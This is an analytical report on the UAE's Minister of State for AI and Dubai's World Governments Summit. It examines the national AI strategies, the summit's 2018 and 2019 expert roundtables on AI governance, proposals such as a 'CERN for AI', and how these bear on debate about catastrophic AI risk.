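# The UAE's Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and Dubai's World Governments Summit as Platforms for Debate on AI Risk

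## The minister, the summit and the risks under discussion

In October 2017 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) became the first country to appoint a minister for artificial intelligence. The minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, still holds the post and also helps to run the World Governments Summit, a yearly conference in Dubai hosted by the UAE government. At the summit, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other technology leaders have warned about advanced AI and suggested ways to govern it, while Emirati officials have mostly talked about growth and better public services.

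The UAE's Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and the World Governments Summit can bring AI risk into public debate, but it is less clear whether they have done anything more about it. To judge that, readers need to know who holds the post and who runs the summit, how much of the Emirati state supports them, and which dangers people mean by "AI risk".

### Seven emirates, two centres of power

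The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each under a hereditary ruler. It has about 10 million people, nearly 90% of them expatriates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, which chooses a president from among its members, and the president appoints a prime minister and a cabinet. Abu Dhabi has held the presidency since the federation began in 1971, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2024* (2024), a survey of political liberties by an American organisation. By convention, the ruler of Dubai serves as prime minister. The current president is Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan of Abu Dhabi, and the prime minister is Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum of Dubai.

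The UAE holds limited elections for a federal council, but the council only advises. Political parties are illegal, and all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with the seven rulers, according to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026). A minister can therefore move quickly once the prime minister agrees, with no parliament able to block the minister's plans and no opposition party to ask in public whether they worked.

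According to BTI's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), a country report from Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest emirate, leads the federation in practice, though Dubai can still influence decisions. Al Olama holds a federal post but is tied to Dubai. The prime minister he serves is also Dubai's ruler, and several of his other jobs are in Dubai institutions. Abu Dhabi has its own AI institutions, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, where Al Olama sits on an advisory board.

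The emirates also keep every power that the constitution does not assign to the federation. The crown prince of Sharjah used this autonomy in 2026 when he ordered his own government to bring in AI assistants faster. In June of that year the prime minister announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, with Al Olama at its head. According to Ata's *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (2026), the authority's duties include keeping federal and local bodies aligned, which suggests that they do not always act together. A speech by Al Olama is good evidence of what the prime minister's circle thinks about AI, but much weaker evidence of what Abu Dhabi will fund, build or permit.

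### The two hosts

A Minister of State in the UAE sits in the cabinet and has a brief, but does not necessarily head a ministry. Al Olama's brief initially covered AI and expanded in July 2020 to include the digital economy and remote work, according to his official UAE Cabinet biography, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. His degree is in business administration, and he worked in finance, telecommunications and government before his appointment.

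Mohammad Al Gergawi made Omar Sultan Al Olama director of the organisation behind the summit in July 2016, fifteen months before Al Olama became AI minister, according to Emirates 24/7's *Gergawi names new director of WGS*. Al Olama is now its vice chair. Since 2023 he has also been director general of the Prime Minister's Office and of the Dubai Crown Prince's Office, the latter according to the Milken Institute's *His Excellency Omar Sultan Al Olama*, a speaker's biography that he supplied himself.

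Al Gergawi is the senior of the two. He has been Minister of Cabinet Affairs since 2006, overseeing the federal government's strategy, and he chairs both the summit and Dubai's Executive Office, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Mohammad bin Abdullah Al Gergawi*. Al Olama is vice chair of the summit. Al Gergawi is also managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation, which runs technology projects for the emirate, and Al Olama is his deputy there. The Prime Minister's Office, which Al Olama directs, is part of Al Gergawi's ministry. Agreement between the AI minister and the summit is therefore not agreement between independent sources.

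Al Gergawi interviewed Musk on stage in 2017, and Al Olama has since interviewed other company leaders, including Altman. As AI minister, Al Olama could one day have to regulate his guests' products, but he also chairs the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy, and his official biography presents the UAE as "a prime test-bed for AI innovations". He therefore has little reason to press a chief executive on the company's own safety record, though he may well ask about risk in general. The guest can put a proposal directly to a member of a government, which few conference interviews allow.

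### How the summit works

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid founded the event in 2013 as the Government Summit, a forum for exchanging ideas about public services. In January 2016 the government renamed it the World Government Summit and turned it into a permanent organisation that publishes research and holds events throughout the year, as Emirates 24/7 reported in *It's 'World Government Summit'*. The summit's website lists the 2023 edition under the singular name and the 2024 edition under the plural, World Governments Summit. Some official biographies and press reports still use the singular.

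Whatever its legal form, the World Governments Summit is a state event. It describes its organisation as "global, neutral, non-profit", but its neutrality is hard to accept, because the 2016 announcement named the UAE government as the organiser, and the chairman and both vice chairs, Al Olama and Ohood Al Roumi, are ministers. In November 2026 the foreign ministry and the organisation together briefed more than 100 ambassadors and diplomats on the next edition, as the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reported in *أكثر من 100 سفير ودبلوماسي يشاركون في اللقاء التنسيقي* (2026). Human Rights Watch, in *World Report 2026* (2026), counts hosting global events among the ways the UAE is trying to improve its reputation abroad, and a conference for heads of government fits that description well.

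The main programme lasts three days and consists mostly of short interviews and panels, often moderated by foreign journalists. In 2026 Richard Quest of CNN questioned the heads of the International Monetary Fund and Airbus, and Mike Allen of the American news company Axios shared a stage with the heads of IBM and Ericsson. The organisers also hold single-subject forums and ministerial meetings, and give awards, including one for the world's best minister. They publish reports with outside institutions and run a survey of ministers. AI is one subject among many. It appeared in the title of one of the six themes for 2024 but in none of the five for 2026, although speakers talked about it a great deal that year.

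The event has roughly doubled in ten years. The organisers expected more than 3,000 participants from 125 countries in 2016, according to the World Governments Summit's *US President Barack Obama to Address Leaders at World Government Summit* (2016). For the edition of 3 to 5 February 2026, the Dubai Media Office's *Guided by the vision of UAE President and Mohammed bin Rashid WGS2027* gives these figures:

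| Summit of February 2026 | Official figure |
|---|---|
| Participants | more than 6,250 |
| Governments represented | over 150 |
| Ministers | more than 500 |
| Chief executives | more than 700 |
| Dialogue sessions | more than 445 |
| Global forums | 25 |
| Ministerial and high-level meetings | more than 45 |
| Strategic reports | 36 |

These numbers are reliable only as orders of magnitude. Dennehy's *Rise of AI is redefining human capabilities, Mohammed Al Gergawi says* reported on the opening day that organisers expected at least 6,250 people, and the official participant total afterwards was "more than 6,250". The forecast may have been very accurate, but it is more likely that the organisers were counting registrations both times.

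The number of national leaders is even less certain. Dennehy reported that 40 or more heads of state and government were expected, and the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad listed over 15 deputies separately. On the eve of the event, the Dubai Media Office's *UAE President and Mohammed bin Rashid welcome the UAE guests* (2026) combined the two groups, giving a total of more than 60 "heads of state and government and their deputies". A week later, the organisers' press release, which the London newspaper City AM carried as *World Governments Summit 2027 Date Announced, Following Largest-Ever Global Participation* (2026), left out the deputies and gave the figure as 60 heads of state. The Malaysian state agency Bernama repeated that number in *World Governments Summit Concludes in Dubai with Record Participation* (2026), while Graphic Online, a Ghanaian news site, reported "more than 35". The discrepancy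 doesn't bear on AI, but claims about what the summit achieved also spread through official statements and the news outlets that repeat them.

### Which risks people mean

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago no longer is. The companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called *frontier labs*. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. People disagree about what would count as AGI and when it will arrive.

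*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes mass harm. This could happen through misuse, such as someone using a capable model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. It could also happen through loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. *Existential risk* is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or is permanently disempowered.

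Job loss, bias and privacy are separate from catastrophic risk, though officials often call them all AI risk. A call centre may replace its staff with software, a bank's model may turn down applicants from one district, or a company may train a system on medical records without consent. These harms can be serious, and many people already suffer them, but a government can usually see them happening, compensate the victims and change the rules. It may not get that chance after a catastrophe, so people who worry about catastrophic risk ask for preventive measures, such as tests before a model's release or agreements between states. A good privacy law is therefore not evidence that a government is preparing for the loss of control over a frontier model.

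Some cases are harder to classify. In October 2026 Al Olama spoke of the need to "minimise catastrophes" from autonomous weapons and urged the major powers to agree on rules for AI in destructive systems, as Christou reported in *'Minimise catastrophes'* (2026). This concern is about both mass harm and which weapons armies choose to use. A weapons treaty could succeed completely without affecting what a frontier lab trains or releases.

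Most of what Emirati officials say about AI has a different emphasis, *opportunity-first framing*, in which AI is mainly a source of growth and better government, and failure to adopt it is a leading risk. According to Dennehy, Al Gergawi opened the 2026 summit by recalling that Socrates had thought writing weakened memory, and told the audience that the future belonged to people with "audacity and courage" and not to the fearful. Al Olama said in October 2026 that the UAE would not press the brakes on AI, but called its position balanced, as Al Bayan reported in *عمر العلماء* (2026). The report of his warning about weapons appeared six days later. The two statements are consistent, because an official who takes the opportunity-first view can believe in the dangers and still choose adoption when caution would slow it.

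### The records and who makes them

The evidence about the minister and the summit comes from the documents that set up the post, reports from expert roundtables, recordings and news stories of stage sessions, interviews with the minister, surveys, laws and institutions. These sources support different claims. A recording is excellent evidence of what Musk said in Dubai, but not that anyone acted on it. An interview with Al Olama is evidence of the position he wants to be known for. A published law proves that a rule exists, but not that anyone enforces it.

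A weakness of much of this material is that the Emirati state helped produce it. The summit's organisers invite the speakers, set the subjects and choose the interviewer, who may be a minister. If nobody on stage asks about a danger, that may mean only that none of the participants wanted to raise it. Independent scrutiny inside the country is limited. Human Rights Watch describes severe restrictions on free expression, association and assembly. State Media Monitor, a research project, reports that the UAE ranked 158th in the 2026 press freedom index of Reporters Without Borders, up six places from the year before. It also describes large government-owned groups as central to the country's media sector. Al Bayan belongs to one of these groups, Dubai Media Incorporated, where Al Gergawi was once managing director.

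Much of the coverage also repeats reports from WAM, which newspapers print under their own headlines. Nukta's *World Governments Summit 2026 opens in Dubai with record global participation* (2026) calls WAM a "state-run" news agency. The World Governments Summit's *Global Government Regulatory & Justice Forum convenes in Dubai* (2026) is a WAM report that the organisers posted on their own site as a press release. Foreign outlets do attend, and Aletihad reported that organisers expected over 840 journalists in 2026. It also counted 44 media partners, which have some reason to be polite about the summit to protect their partnerships. The partners listed on the summit's website include Nikkei Asia and the Russian state broadcaster RT.

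Three news stories about one session may all rely on a single source, in which case their agreement adds little. Full recordings and the texts of laws are more reliable, as are remarks by guests who contradicted their hosts, since a press office had no reason to invent those remarks.

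## What the founding documents say the minister is for

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced the UAE's first AI strategy on Monday 16 October 2017, according to Khaleej Times' *The UAE seeks to be a major hub for developing AI techniques* (2017), and that Thursday appointed Al Olama, then 27, as the minister to carry it out. The strategy is therefore the first place to look for the post's purpose.

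### The strategy of October 2017

The strategy is part of UAE Centennial 2071, a plan to make the UAE the best country in the world by its hundredth anniversary. Sheikh Mohammed presented AI as the successor to "smart government", an earlier programme of digital public services. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' launch statement, *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is mostly about efficiency. It says, for example, that governments could use AI to predict traffic jams and could save up to 50% by cutting paperwork.

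The UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* names nine sectors: transport, health, space, renewable energy, water, technology, education, environment and traffic. Each has a short aim, such as fewer accidents, less chronic disease or more trees. The list presents AI as the remedy for any danger it mentions.

The founding documents also promise legal rules for AI. The launch statement includes a legal framework for "the human and machine working relationship", and the strategy's last theme includes a law on the safe use of AI. Neither text defines "safe". Another theme of the strategy is the full integration of AI into medical and security services, where such a law would matter most, but the strategy does not require the law to be in place first. None of the founding documents records that the government passed it.

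The UAE Ministry of Economy's *الذكاء الاصطناعي بدولة الإمارات العربية المتحدة* (2018), a report on AI in the UAE, gives a fuller account. Under governance, it lists the safe-use law, a national AI council and a global protocol that the UAE would develop with other leading governments. It also gives a target of 100% reliance on AI for services and data analysis across all government bodies by 2031. Rasheed later repeats this target in *UAE leads global AI adoption with 97% usage and major investments*. Read literally, the target would not let an agency decide that AI is wrong for a particular service.

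The ministry's economic projections are weaker than they look. Citing international studies that it does not name, the ministry expected AI to raise GDP by 35% by 2031 and to halve the government's annual spending. It also predicted that the strategy would return about AED 22 billion ($6 billion) a year across many sectors. The report puts a price on four of the gains:

- cheaper transport, AED 900 million
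- less pollution, AED 1.5 billion
- fewer road accidents, AED 2 billion
- a more efficient transport sector in Dubai, AED 18 billion

These add up to AED 22.4 billion, so the return on a national AI strategy seems to be a forecast about transport, most of it in one emirate. (An English summary, TradeArabia's *AI 'will help increase UAE GDP by 35pc'* (2018), gives the pollution figure as 5.1 billion, which spoils the sum. Somebody probably swapped the digits.)

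The ministry was also ambivalent about job losses. It listed unemployment and inequality among the drawbacks of the new technologies, but it counted a smaller foreign workforce as a benefit, because this would change the make-up of the population and reduce the money that workers send abroad. Most of the country's residents are expatriates, so the same job loss could count as both a harm and a benefit.

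### The "most prepared country"

The 31-member cabinet of 19 October 2017 included, besides Al Olama, new ministers of state for advanced sciences and for food security. Sheikh Mohammed explained the AI post by saying, "We want the UAE to become the world's most prepared country for artificial intelligence" (Salama, *Mohammad Bin Rashid reveals reshuffled UAE Cabinet*). In his Arabic tweet, which The Express Tribune (2017) reproduced, he called AI the next global wave. TahawulTech (2017) quoted him as saying the goal was to be "one of the most advanced countries" in AI.

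The October announcements do not mention the warning about AI that Musk had given at the summit eight months earlier, or any danger of that kind. Al Olama later made clear in his foreword to the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* that preparing for AI meant competing to lead rather than guarding against disaster. Being the most prepared country, he wrote, involves much more than passing laws in response to change. It means "proactively changing the world first".

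Sheikh Mohammed did mention one harm on the day of the reshuffle, saying advanced technology would create new jobs but make half of existing ones redundant within ten years. He gave that problem to Ahmad Belhoul Al Falasi, the minister of state for higher education, whose brief now included advanced skills.

The cabinet list has a Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence but no ministry of AI. Some early reports described a new ministry, including The New Arab's *Three more ministries added to UAE's mammoth government* (2017) and one from the Ministry of Economy. The Ministry of Economy also said the reshuffle had created a ministry of science fiction, presumably meaning advanced sciences.

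The official description of his duties has barely changed. According to a UAE Government page (2025), he is responsible for improving government performance by investing in AI tools and applying them in various sectors. An older biography, INSEAD's *H.E. Omar Sultan Al Olama*, has almost the same sentence. In 2018, the Ministry of Economy named his two core tasks as carrying out the strategy and making the UAE a centre for developing AI technology and legislation. The second task could include writing safety rules, but it could equally mean attracting companies by keeping rules light.

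Al Olama has described the job more cautiously. He told reporters that much of it was about winning public confidence and avoiding serious errors (Taipei Times, 2022). The dangers under discussion included biased systems in public services. He said the job also "entails that there's no controversy around the deployment". That is a reasonable aim for someone introducing a technology but would be an odd one for a regulator, who sometimes has to cause controversy by stopping a deployment.

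### How the brief grew

In March 2018 the cabinet formed a council to oversee the use of AI in government departments and education. Al Olama chaired the ten-member council, according to The National. It later became the UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain, which describes its task as proposing policies that create an "A.I.-friendly ecosystem", advancing research and speeding up adoption.

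In July 2020, a wide restructuring after the first months of the pandemic added the digital economy and remote work to his portfolio. The UAE Cabinet's *President approves new structure of UAE Government* uses "teleworking" in some versions of his new title and "remote work" in others, and lists AI either first or second, though the variation probably means little. The same announcement put other people in charge of cybersecurity and digital government, two subjects close to AI.

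In April 2022 he became chair of a Council for Digital Economy, which came with a strategy to increase the sector's contribution to GDP, according to the Dubai Media Office. When he took over the Prime Minister's Office in February 2023, he kept his existing duties. None of these additions gave him responsibility for controlling dangerous AI. His UAE Cabinet biography lists even the personal data protection law among initiatives to speed up the digital economy's growth.

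According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy to reinfore its global leadership* (2024), his office and the office of the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology also wrote the UAE's official position on international AI policy, which the cabinet approved in October 2024. This work gave him a more direct way to influence AI risk than any of his economic jobs, though he shared the drafting and the cabinet made the final decision.

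### The 2031 strategy, objective by objective

The cabinet approved the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 in 2019. Some sources confuse it with the much shorter strategy of October 2017. The 2031 strategy has eight objectives, and words such as "risk" and "safe" mean something different in nearly every one.

| Objective | Main measures | Risk, safety or governance |
|---|---|---|
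| 1. Build a reputation as an AI destination | A national brand called UAI | A seal of approval for safe and ethical AI |
| 2. Make priority sectors more competitive | Pilots in energy, transport, tourism, health and cybersecurity | AI as a risk or opportunity for cybersecurity |
| 3. Develop an ecosystem for AI | Start-up support, incentives for foreign firms | Investments too risky for one investor |
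| 4. Adopt AI in public services | Funding for ideas that solve national problems | Safer citizens, in a country with many road deaths |
| 5. Train people for future jobs | Courses for residents, students and officials | Jobs that automation may replace |
| 6. Bring in research capability | A virtual institute, visits by leading researchers | An award for good governance or social value |
| 7. Provide data and infrastructure | Shared public data | Privacy and secure storage |
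| 8. Ensure strong governance and regulation | A national review, an expert roundtable, an international panel | Ethics, data, cybersecurity and "global risks from AI" |

The strategy's main economic claim is that AI could add AED 335 billion to the country's output, an increase of 26%. The government assumed that every industry would automate as far as current technology allowed, so the figure is a ceiling, as the words "up to" in the foreword indicate. The strategy also cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC of AED 353 billion, or 13.6% of GDP, by 2030. The government called the similarity of the two figures "almost a coincidence", since the methods were different.

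The seal of approval is the closest thing in the strategy to a safety check on products. The government planned four levels, for the public sector, the private sector, institutions and individual products, with requirements based on international standards. But the strategy lists the seal under its objective on reputation and sets no penalty for selling AI without it. A scheme like this can reward careful companies, but careless ones can avoid its requirements by not applying.

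The strategy covers job loss in more detail than any other harm. The government reported that automation could affect almost 300,000 administrative and government jobs, about 125,000 of them held by Emiratis, and that around 70% of employed Emiratis worked in the public sector. It proposed retraining and career advice. The government acknowledged that the numbers are uncertain because they rest partly on American job descriptions. Still, the strategy identifies who could be affected and includes a plan to help them, and it contains nothing comparable for catastrophic risk.

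Objective 8 comes closest to that subject. The government accepted that the speed of AI research makes safe and ethical development hard to ensure. It told the AI council to review national approaches to data, ethics and cybersecurity, along with foreign legislation and "global risks from AI", which the strategy does not specify. The government also wanted to work with France and others on an intergovernmental body for AI, modelled on the United Nations' climate panel, to help put future regulation on a firmer basis. Al Olama's office was "actively working" on this, so creating an international institution was Emirati policy several years before Altman proposed one in Dubai.

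The strategy largely dismisses more speculative dangers. In a passage on governance, the government said that AI policy discussions can easily fall into "abstract or implausible science fiction", and proposed to avoid this through practical experience. It hoped to find unintended consequences early by running AI systems itself. This can reveal faults such as a chatbot giving bad advice about visas, but it is a poor way to prepare for a catastrophe. In fairness, the AI systems of 2018 were far weaker than today's and a government had more pressing things to worry about, but the strategy runs to 2031 and so covers today's systems too.

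### What the minister can do alone

According to the strategy, the AI minister's office brokers partnerships, supports other ministries and trains officials. The government wanted all senior leaders, from directors-general to ministers, to learn about AI. The office can also pay for research, and it funded an algorithm to detect tuberculosis in X-rays. But the strategy gives no budget for the office, and it is unclear how much money the minister controls.

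None of the founding documents gives Al Olama the power to license an AI system, inspect a company or order a product off the market. Such powers would normally come from a law, which he can argue for but not issue, or from a cabinet decision. In 2026, for example, the cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law that would cover the licensing of AI in health care, according to the Dubai Media Office.

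Legal texts could show more precisely what Al Olama's office may do. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (7) of 2017* (2017) created the Office of the Minister of State for Tolerance, but neither the AI strategy nor Al Olama's official biographies cites an equivalent for AI. One may exist, and it might contain powers that the strategy leaves out. An office of this type is also easy to close. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (73) of 2020* (2020) repealed the resolution behind another minister of state's office, on the proposal of the minister of cabinet affairs.

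### Was the post mainly publicity?

The UAE had a reputation for unusual cabinet posts before it appointed an AI minister. When it created posts for happiness and tolerance in 2016, Spencer (2016), in *UAE is officially a 'state for happiness' and 'tolerance'*, described the move as an attempt to remain the most eye-catching nation in the Arab world. Sheikh Mohammed responded to the many questions about the posts in *A Future of Happiness, Tolerance, and Youth*, published by Project Syndicate. The AI post met some of the same suspicion. The New Arab grouped it with the earlier "unorthodox names", although the article's remark about national prestige concerned the country's Mars mission.

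The government's own strategy is better evidence for the charge, since its first objective is to build a reputation and its first measure is a brand. Being first was also part of the appeal. The UAE seems to have appointed the world's first AI minister, if that means a minister with AI in the title, but science and technology ministers elsewhere already dealt with AI. France has since appointed Clara Chappaz as secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, in 2024, and in 2025 Canada made Evan Solomon its minister of AI and Kazakhstan set up a ministry for AI and digital development.

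If the post had been purely for publicity, it would probably have faded once the headlines stopped, as some other ministerial posts did. In the July 2020 restructuring, the Ministry of Community Development took over the happiness portfolio, and the minister for advanced sciences came under the Ministry of Industry. Al Olama's brief grew instead, and he has now held the post for nine years, though part of that may reflect the prime minister's personal trust in him. He has not received every senior AI job. *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, from Middle East AI News, reports that Al Gergawi chairs the 2026 taskforce on agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction). Still, "mainly publicity" is too harsh a description, because the government wanted someone to spread AI through the state as well as to attract attention.

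The founding documents are good evidence of those priorities, because a government has little reason to hide what it is proud of, but they are poor evidence of what happened next. The council's instruction to review global risks from AI shows that somebody in 2018 thought the subject worth mentioning. A published review that named specific risks and made a recommendation that required some sacrifice would show much more.

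## What the summit's expert roundtables produced in 2018 and 2019

The 2031 strategy includes an expert roundtable among its governance measures. The summit had launched the Global Governance of AI Roundtable in February 2018 and held a second one a year later. At these meetings, people who worry about catastrophic risk could suggest policies directly to officials, away from the stage.

### A closed meeting in February 2018

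The first roundtable was a one-day meeting on 10 February 2018. Almost 100 people from more than 20 countries attended, under the auspices of Al Olama, according to The Future Society's press release *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI*. The Future Society is a technology policy think tank that was then based at the Harvard Kennedy School.

In the press release, The Future Society described itself as an invited contributor. In a proposal for a session at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, it said that the minister had commissioned it to lead the organisation of the roundtable, and that over 100 experts had attended. The larger role is more believable, since an organisation writing a press release about a state event has good reason to give the host most of the credit. The attendance is less certain, because Futurism, a technology news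 site with a reporter in the room, reported "over 50" leading thinkers and practitioners.

The think tank also had close ties to the minister's office. Cyrus Hodes, who directed The Future Society's AI Initiative, praised Al Olama's "visionary leadership" in the press release. Hodes later represented the UAE in an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies. The OECD lists him in that group as an adviser to the minister.

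The guests included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk. Researchers from IBM and Amazon also attended. One speaker compared the moment to the threat that led to the Manhattan Project and said the stakes were now higher. Other participants repeated through the day that without immediate action "we will lose everything", Futurism reported.

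The report that came out of the meeting was much calmer. The organisers summarised its main points in a briefing for the next year's participants, which Juárez Mojica (2019), in *Informe que presenta el Comisionado Javier Juárez Mojica*, attached to an account of his trip for Mexico's telecommunications regulator. They wanted governance to rest on human values, though they left open which values the whole world should uphold, a question that had divided the room. They also wanted people to keep some control over AI systems, and measures of AI's effects that looked beyond GDP. Their practical proposals were:

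- regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator relaxes or adapts rules for a supervised, time-limited trial
- data exchanges that would let individuals control how others use their data
- government-sponsored evaluations of AI systems
- AI in public services, to give citizens easier access to information

The organisers listed education, trust, privacy, competence and bias as topics for further study. Neither mass harm nor loss of control appears in the summary. Perhaps the organisers kept to subjects that a ministry could act on, but this left out the danger that had most alarmed some of the guests. The proposal for evaluations matters most for frontier AI, because a government that cannot test a model has to take the developer's word for what the model can do. Britain set up an institute for this kind of testing in 2023, but there is no sign that it got the idea from Dubai.

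### Fourteen groups in 2019

The second roundtable, on 10 February 2019, was much larger. It brought together 250 experts to work on a framework with "international legitimacy", according to the World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable*. The organisers hoped to host the world's authoritative forum on the subject. To get more practical results than in 2018, they planned background papers and two rounds of calls for each topic before the meeting, and asked each participant to choose four of fourteen topics.

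| Theme | Expert groups |
|---|---|
| Mapping AI and its governance | Technical trends; geopolitics; agile governance; explainable AI |
| Governing AI in different contexts | Development of AGI; government capability; developing countries; courts and legal practice |
| Development goals and an international panel | Shared data and AI; international cooperation; the UN's development goals |
| Making AI work for everyone | Safety and cybersecurity; economic and social impact; trust and stories about AI |

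The group on international cooperation dealt with the panel that the UAE hoped to create with France and others. France and Canada developed that idea into the Global Partnership on AI, which started in June 2020. It had 46 member countries by February 2026, including Saudi Arabia, but the OECD's list did not include the UAE.

The experts had enough time to collect ideas but not to design an institution. Emerj, a research firm whose founder Daniel Faggella attended, described dozens of discussions in three or four sessions of about an hour each. Juárez Mojica spent his sessions on technical standards, AI in government, education and civilian drones. He suggested using smart cameras to make Mexican cities safer and licence fees to pay for the systems that drones would need. Another group, chaired by Sarah Dillon of the University of Cambridge, planned to discuss whether negative stories about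 AI were a concern, according to the university's *Dr Sarah Dillon to Chair Expert Group on Narratives of Artificial Intelligence*.

Richard Mallah, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, chaired the session on governing the development of AGI. The institute is an American non-profit that Tallinn co-founded and that campaigns on catastrophic risk. Faggella discussed his firm's survey of AI researchers at the session. Tallinn, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and people from OpenAI also attended the roundtable, but it is unclear whether they joined this session, and no full list of its members seems to be public. Faggella left thinking that AGI was "still not the primary focus" of policy discussions, though more policy experts were starting to take it seriously.

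### The "CERN for AI"

The AGI group does not seem to have published its conclusions either, but some recommendations on AGI survive in a blog post, *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* (Havrda, 2019). Marek Havrda chaired a different discussion, on gradual economic and social change, and was policy director of GoodAI, a Czech company that was itself trying to build general AI. He presented the recommendations as lessons from the whole roundtable, but he may have been choosing the ideas he liked best.

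Havrda wanted more study of what he called mid-term risks. He thought people understood immediate risks, such as those to privacy and cybersecurity, and existential risks fairly well, but knew much less about what might happen in between. Because regulation moves more slowly than technology, he argued, governments needed to work out early when they would have to act. He was right that regulation lags, but he overstated how well people understood existential risk. Researchers in 2019 could describe how people might lose control of an advanced system, but they had no reliable test for whether a particular system was dangerous.

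His own subcommittee's ideas give some sense of the mid-term problems he had in mind. Its members discussed a consumer safety rule requiring human involvement in some personal services, which would also slow job losses. They considered taxing companies on the attention users give their products. They also discussed letting firms with a clear plan for their staff deduct investments from their taxes immediately.

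For AGI itself, Havrda called for a "CERN for AI", modeled on the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. It would hire researchers, buy computers and train models. Havrda thought this would bring the best minds together and allow the highest possible security.

This is very different from an agency that inspects others, such as the one Altman called for in Dubai in 2024. The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI inspectorate would not train its own frontier models. It would need the right to enter other people's laboratories and data centres, rules precise enough for it to check compliance, and penalties for companies that broke them.

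A joint laboratory would directly control only its own models. If a private company or a government outside the project built AGI first, the laboratory's good security would not help. The laboratory could even make the race worse by adding another strong competitor. Havrda saw part of this problem and wanted incentives for private AGI projects to join. If some refused, governments would have to tolerate or restrict them. Restrictions would need inspectors, so a CERN for AI might also need something like an IAEA.

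The comparison with CERN has another weakness. Countries can trust one another more easily at CERN because it publishes its results and does no military work. A laboratory building AGI would probably have to keep its most important results secret, and its members would worry about who could use them, so it would be harder to set up than the comparison suggests.

Havrda also wanted agreements on how to share the benefits of AGI, perhaps through a separate body representing governments, the public, NGOs and businesses. Negotiating these early makes sense, since countries and companies are more likely to promise to share a prize before they know who will win it. He did not propose a formula for the shares or a way to make the winner keep its promise.

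### The ethics report with Deloitte

In February 2019 the summit also published *AI Ethics*, which Ali Hashmi wrote with four colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte. The report set out seven principles for designing AI systems (Hashmi, 2019). The systems should be explainable, transparent, interpretable, and auditable and accountable. Designers should use unbiased data, build in common sense and put humans first. Most of these principles are meant to let people see how a system reached its answer, which helps more against bias than against loss of control. Hashmi traced the human-first principle to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, although many of Asimov's stories are about how those laws go wrong.

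In the report, Hashmi advised organisations to anticipate AGI and to develop risk assessments that track how sophisticated their AI systems are becoming. This was sensible advice, and in 2023 frontier labs began to publish similar policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. But Hashmi treated AGI as much the same thing as artificial consciousness, which confuses the issue, because a system could be very dangerous without being conscious. He also mentioned Musk's fear that AI could end humankind, but only as an opening question that he never answered.

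He ended by proposing a consortium of governments to set global standards for AI ethics. The consortium would write rules, whereas Havrda's laboratory would build AI and an inspectorate would check AI built by others. Deloitte also had a commercial interest in the subject because it advises governments on technology. The report opens with Deloitte's estimate that AI could save the American public sector up to $41.1 billion a year.

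### No clear third edition

The organisers planned to hold the roundtable every year, but there is no clear sign of a third. In a later description of its work, The Future Society mentioned organising it only "in 2018 and 2019".

At the 2024 summit, Al Olama took part in a new roundtable with different guests. According to the World Governments Summit's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI Roundtable*, they included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Alexander Karp of Palantir, Yann LeCun of Meta, and officials from countries such as Egypt, Colombia and Lithuania. Few, if any, were known mainly for work on catastrophic risk.

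The minister's AI Office published an account of the discussion, the UAE Government's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025), which does not mention the earlier series. The delegates called for a global ethical code and for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. They also worried that bad actors move faster than good ones, but the account does not discuss what bad actors might do with open models, which a developer cannot recall once released.

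The delegates' "consistent message" was that there was nothing to fear from AI, because it had a limited ability to deal with the real world. Some of their reasoning resembles LeCun's long-standing argument that language models cannot reason or plan. Later models have made that claim outdated, and it was a poor basis for reassurance even then, because the same delegates expected significant progress within five years on systems that could reason, which would weaken their main reason not to worry.

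### What reached the OECD AI Principles

A smaller meeting in Dubai had a much clearer result. The OECD's expert group on AI held its fourth and last meeting there on 8 and 9 February 2019. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions and universities, and its task was to propose principles for trustworthy AI. Al Olama's office hosted the meeting, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had hosted the previous one.

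The members reviewed the full text in Dubai and approved it in general, according to Juárez Mojica, who also co-moderated a subgroup that finished its proposed definition of AI. An OECD committee used the group's work to draft a formal recommendation, which it approved in mid-March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The G20 drew on this recommendation, better known as the OECD AI Principles, for its own AI principles that June.

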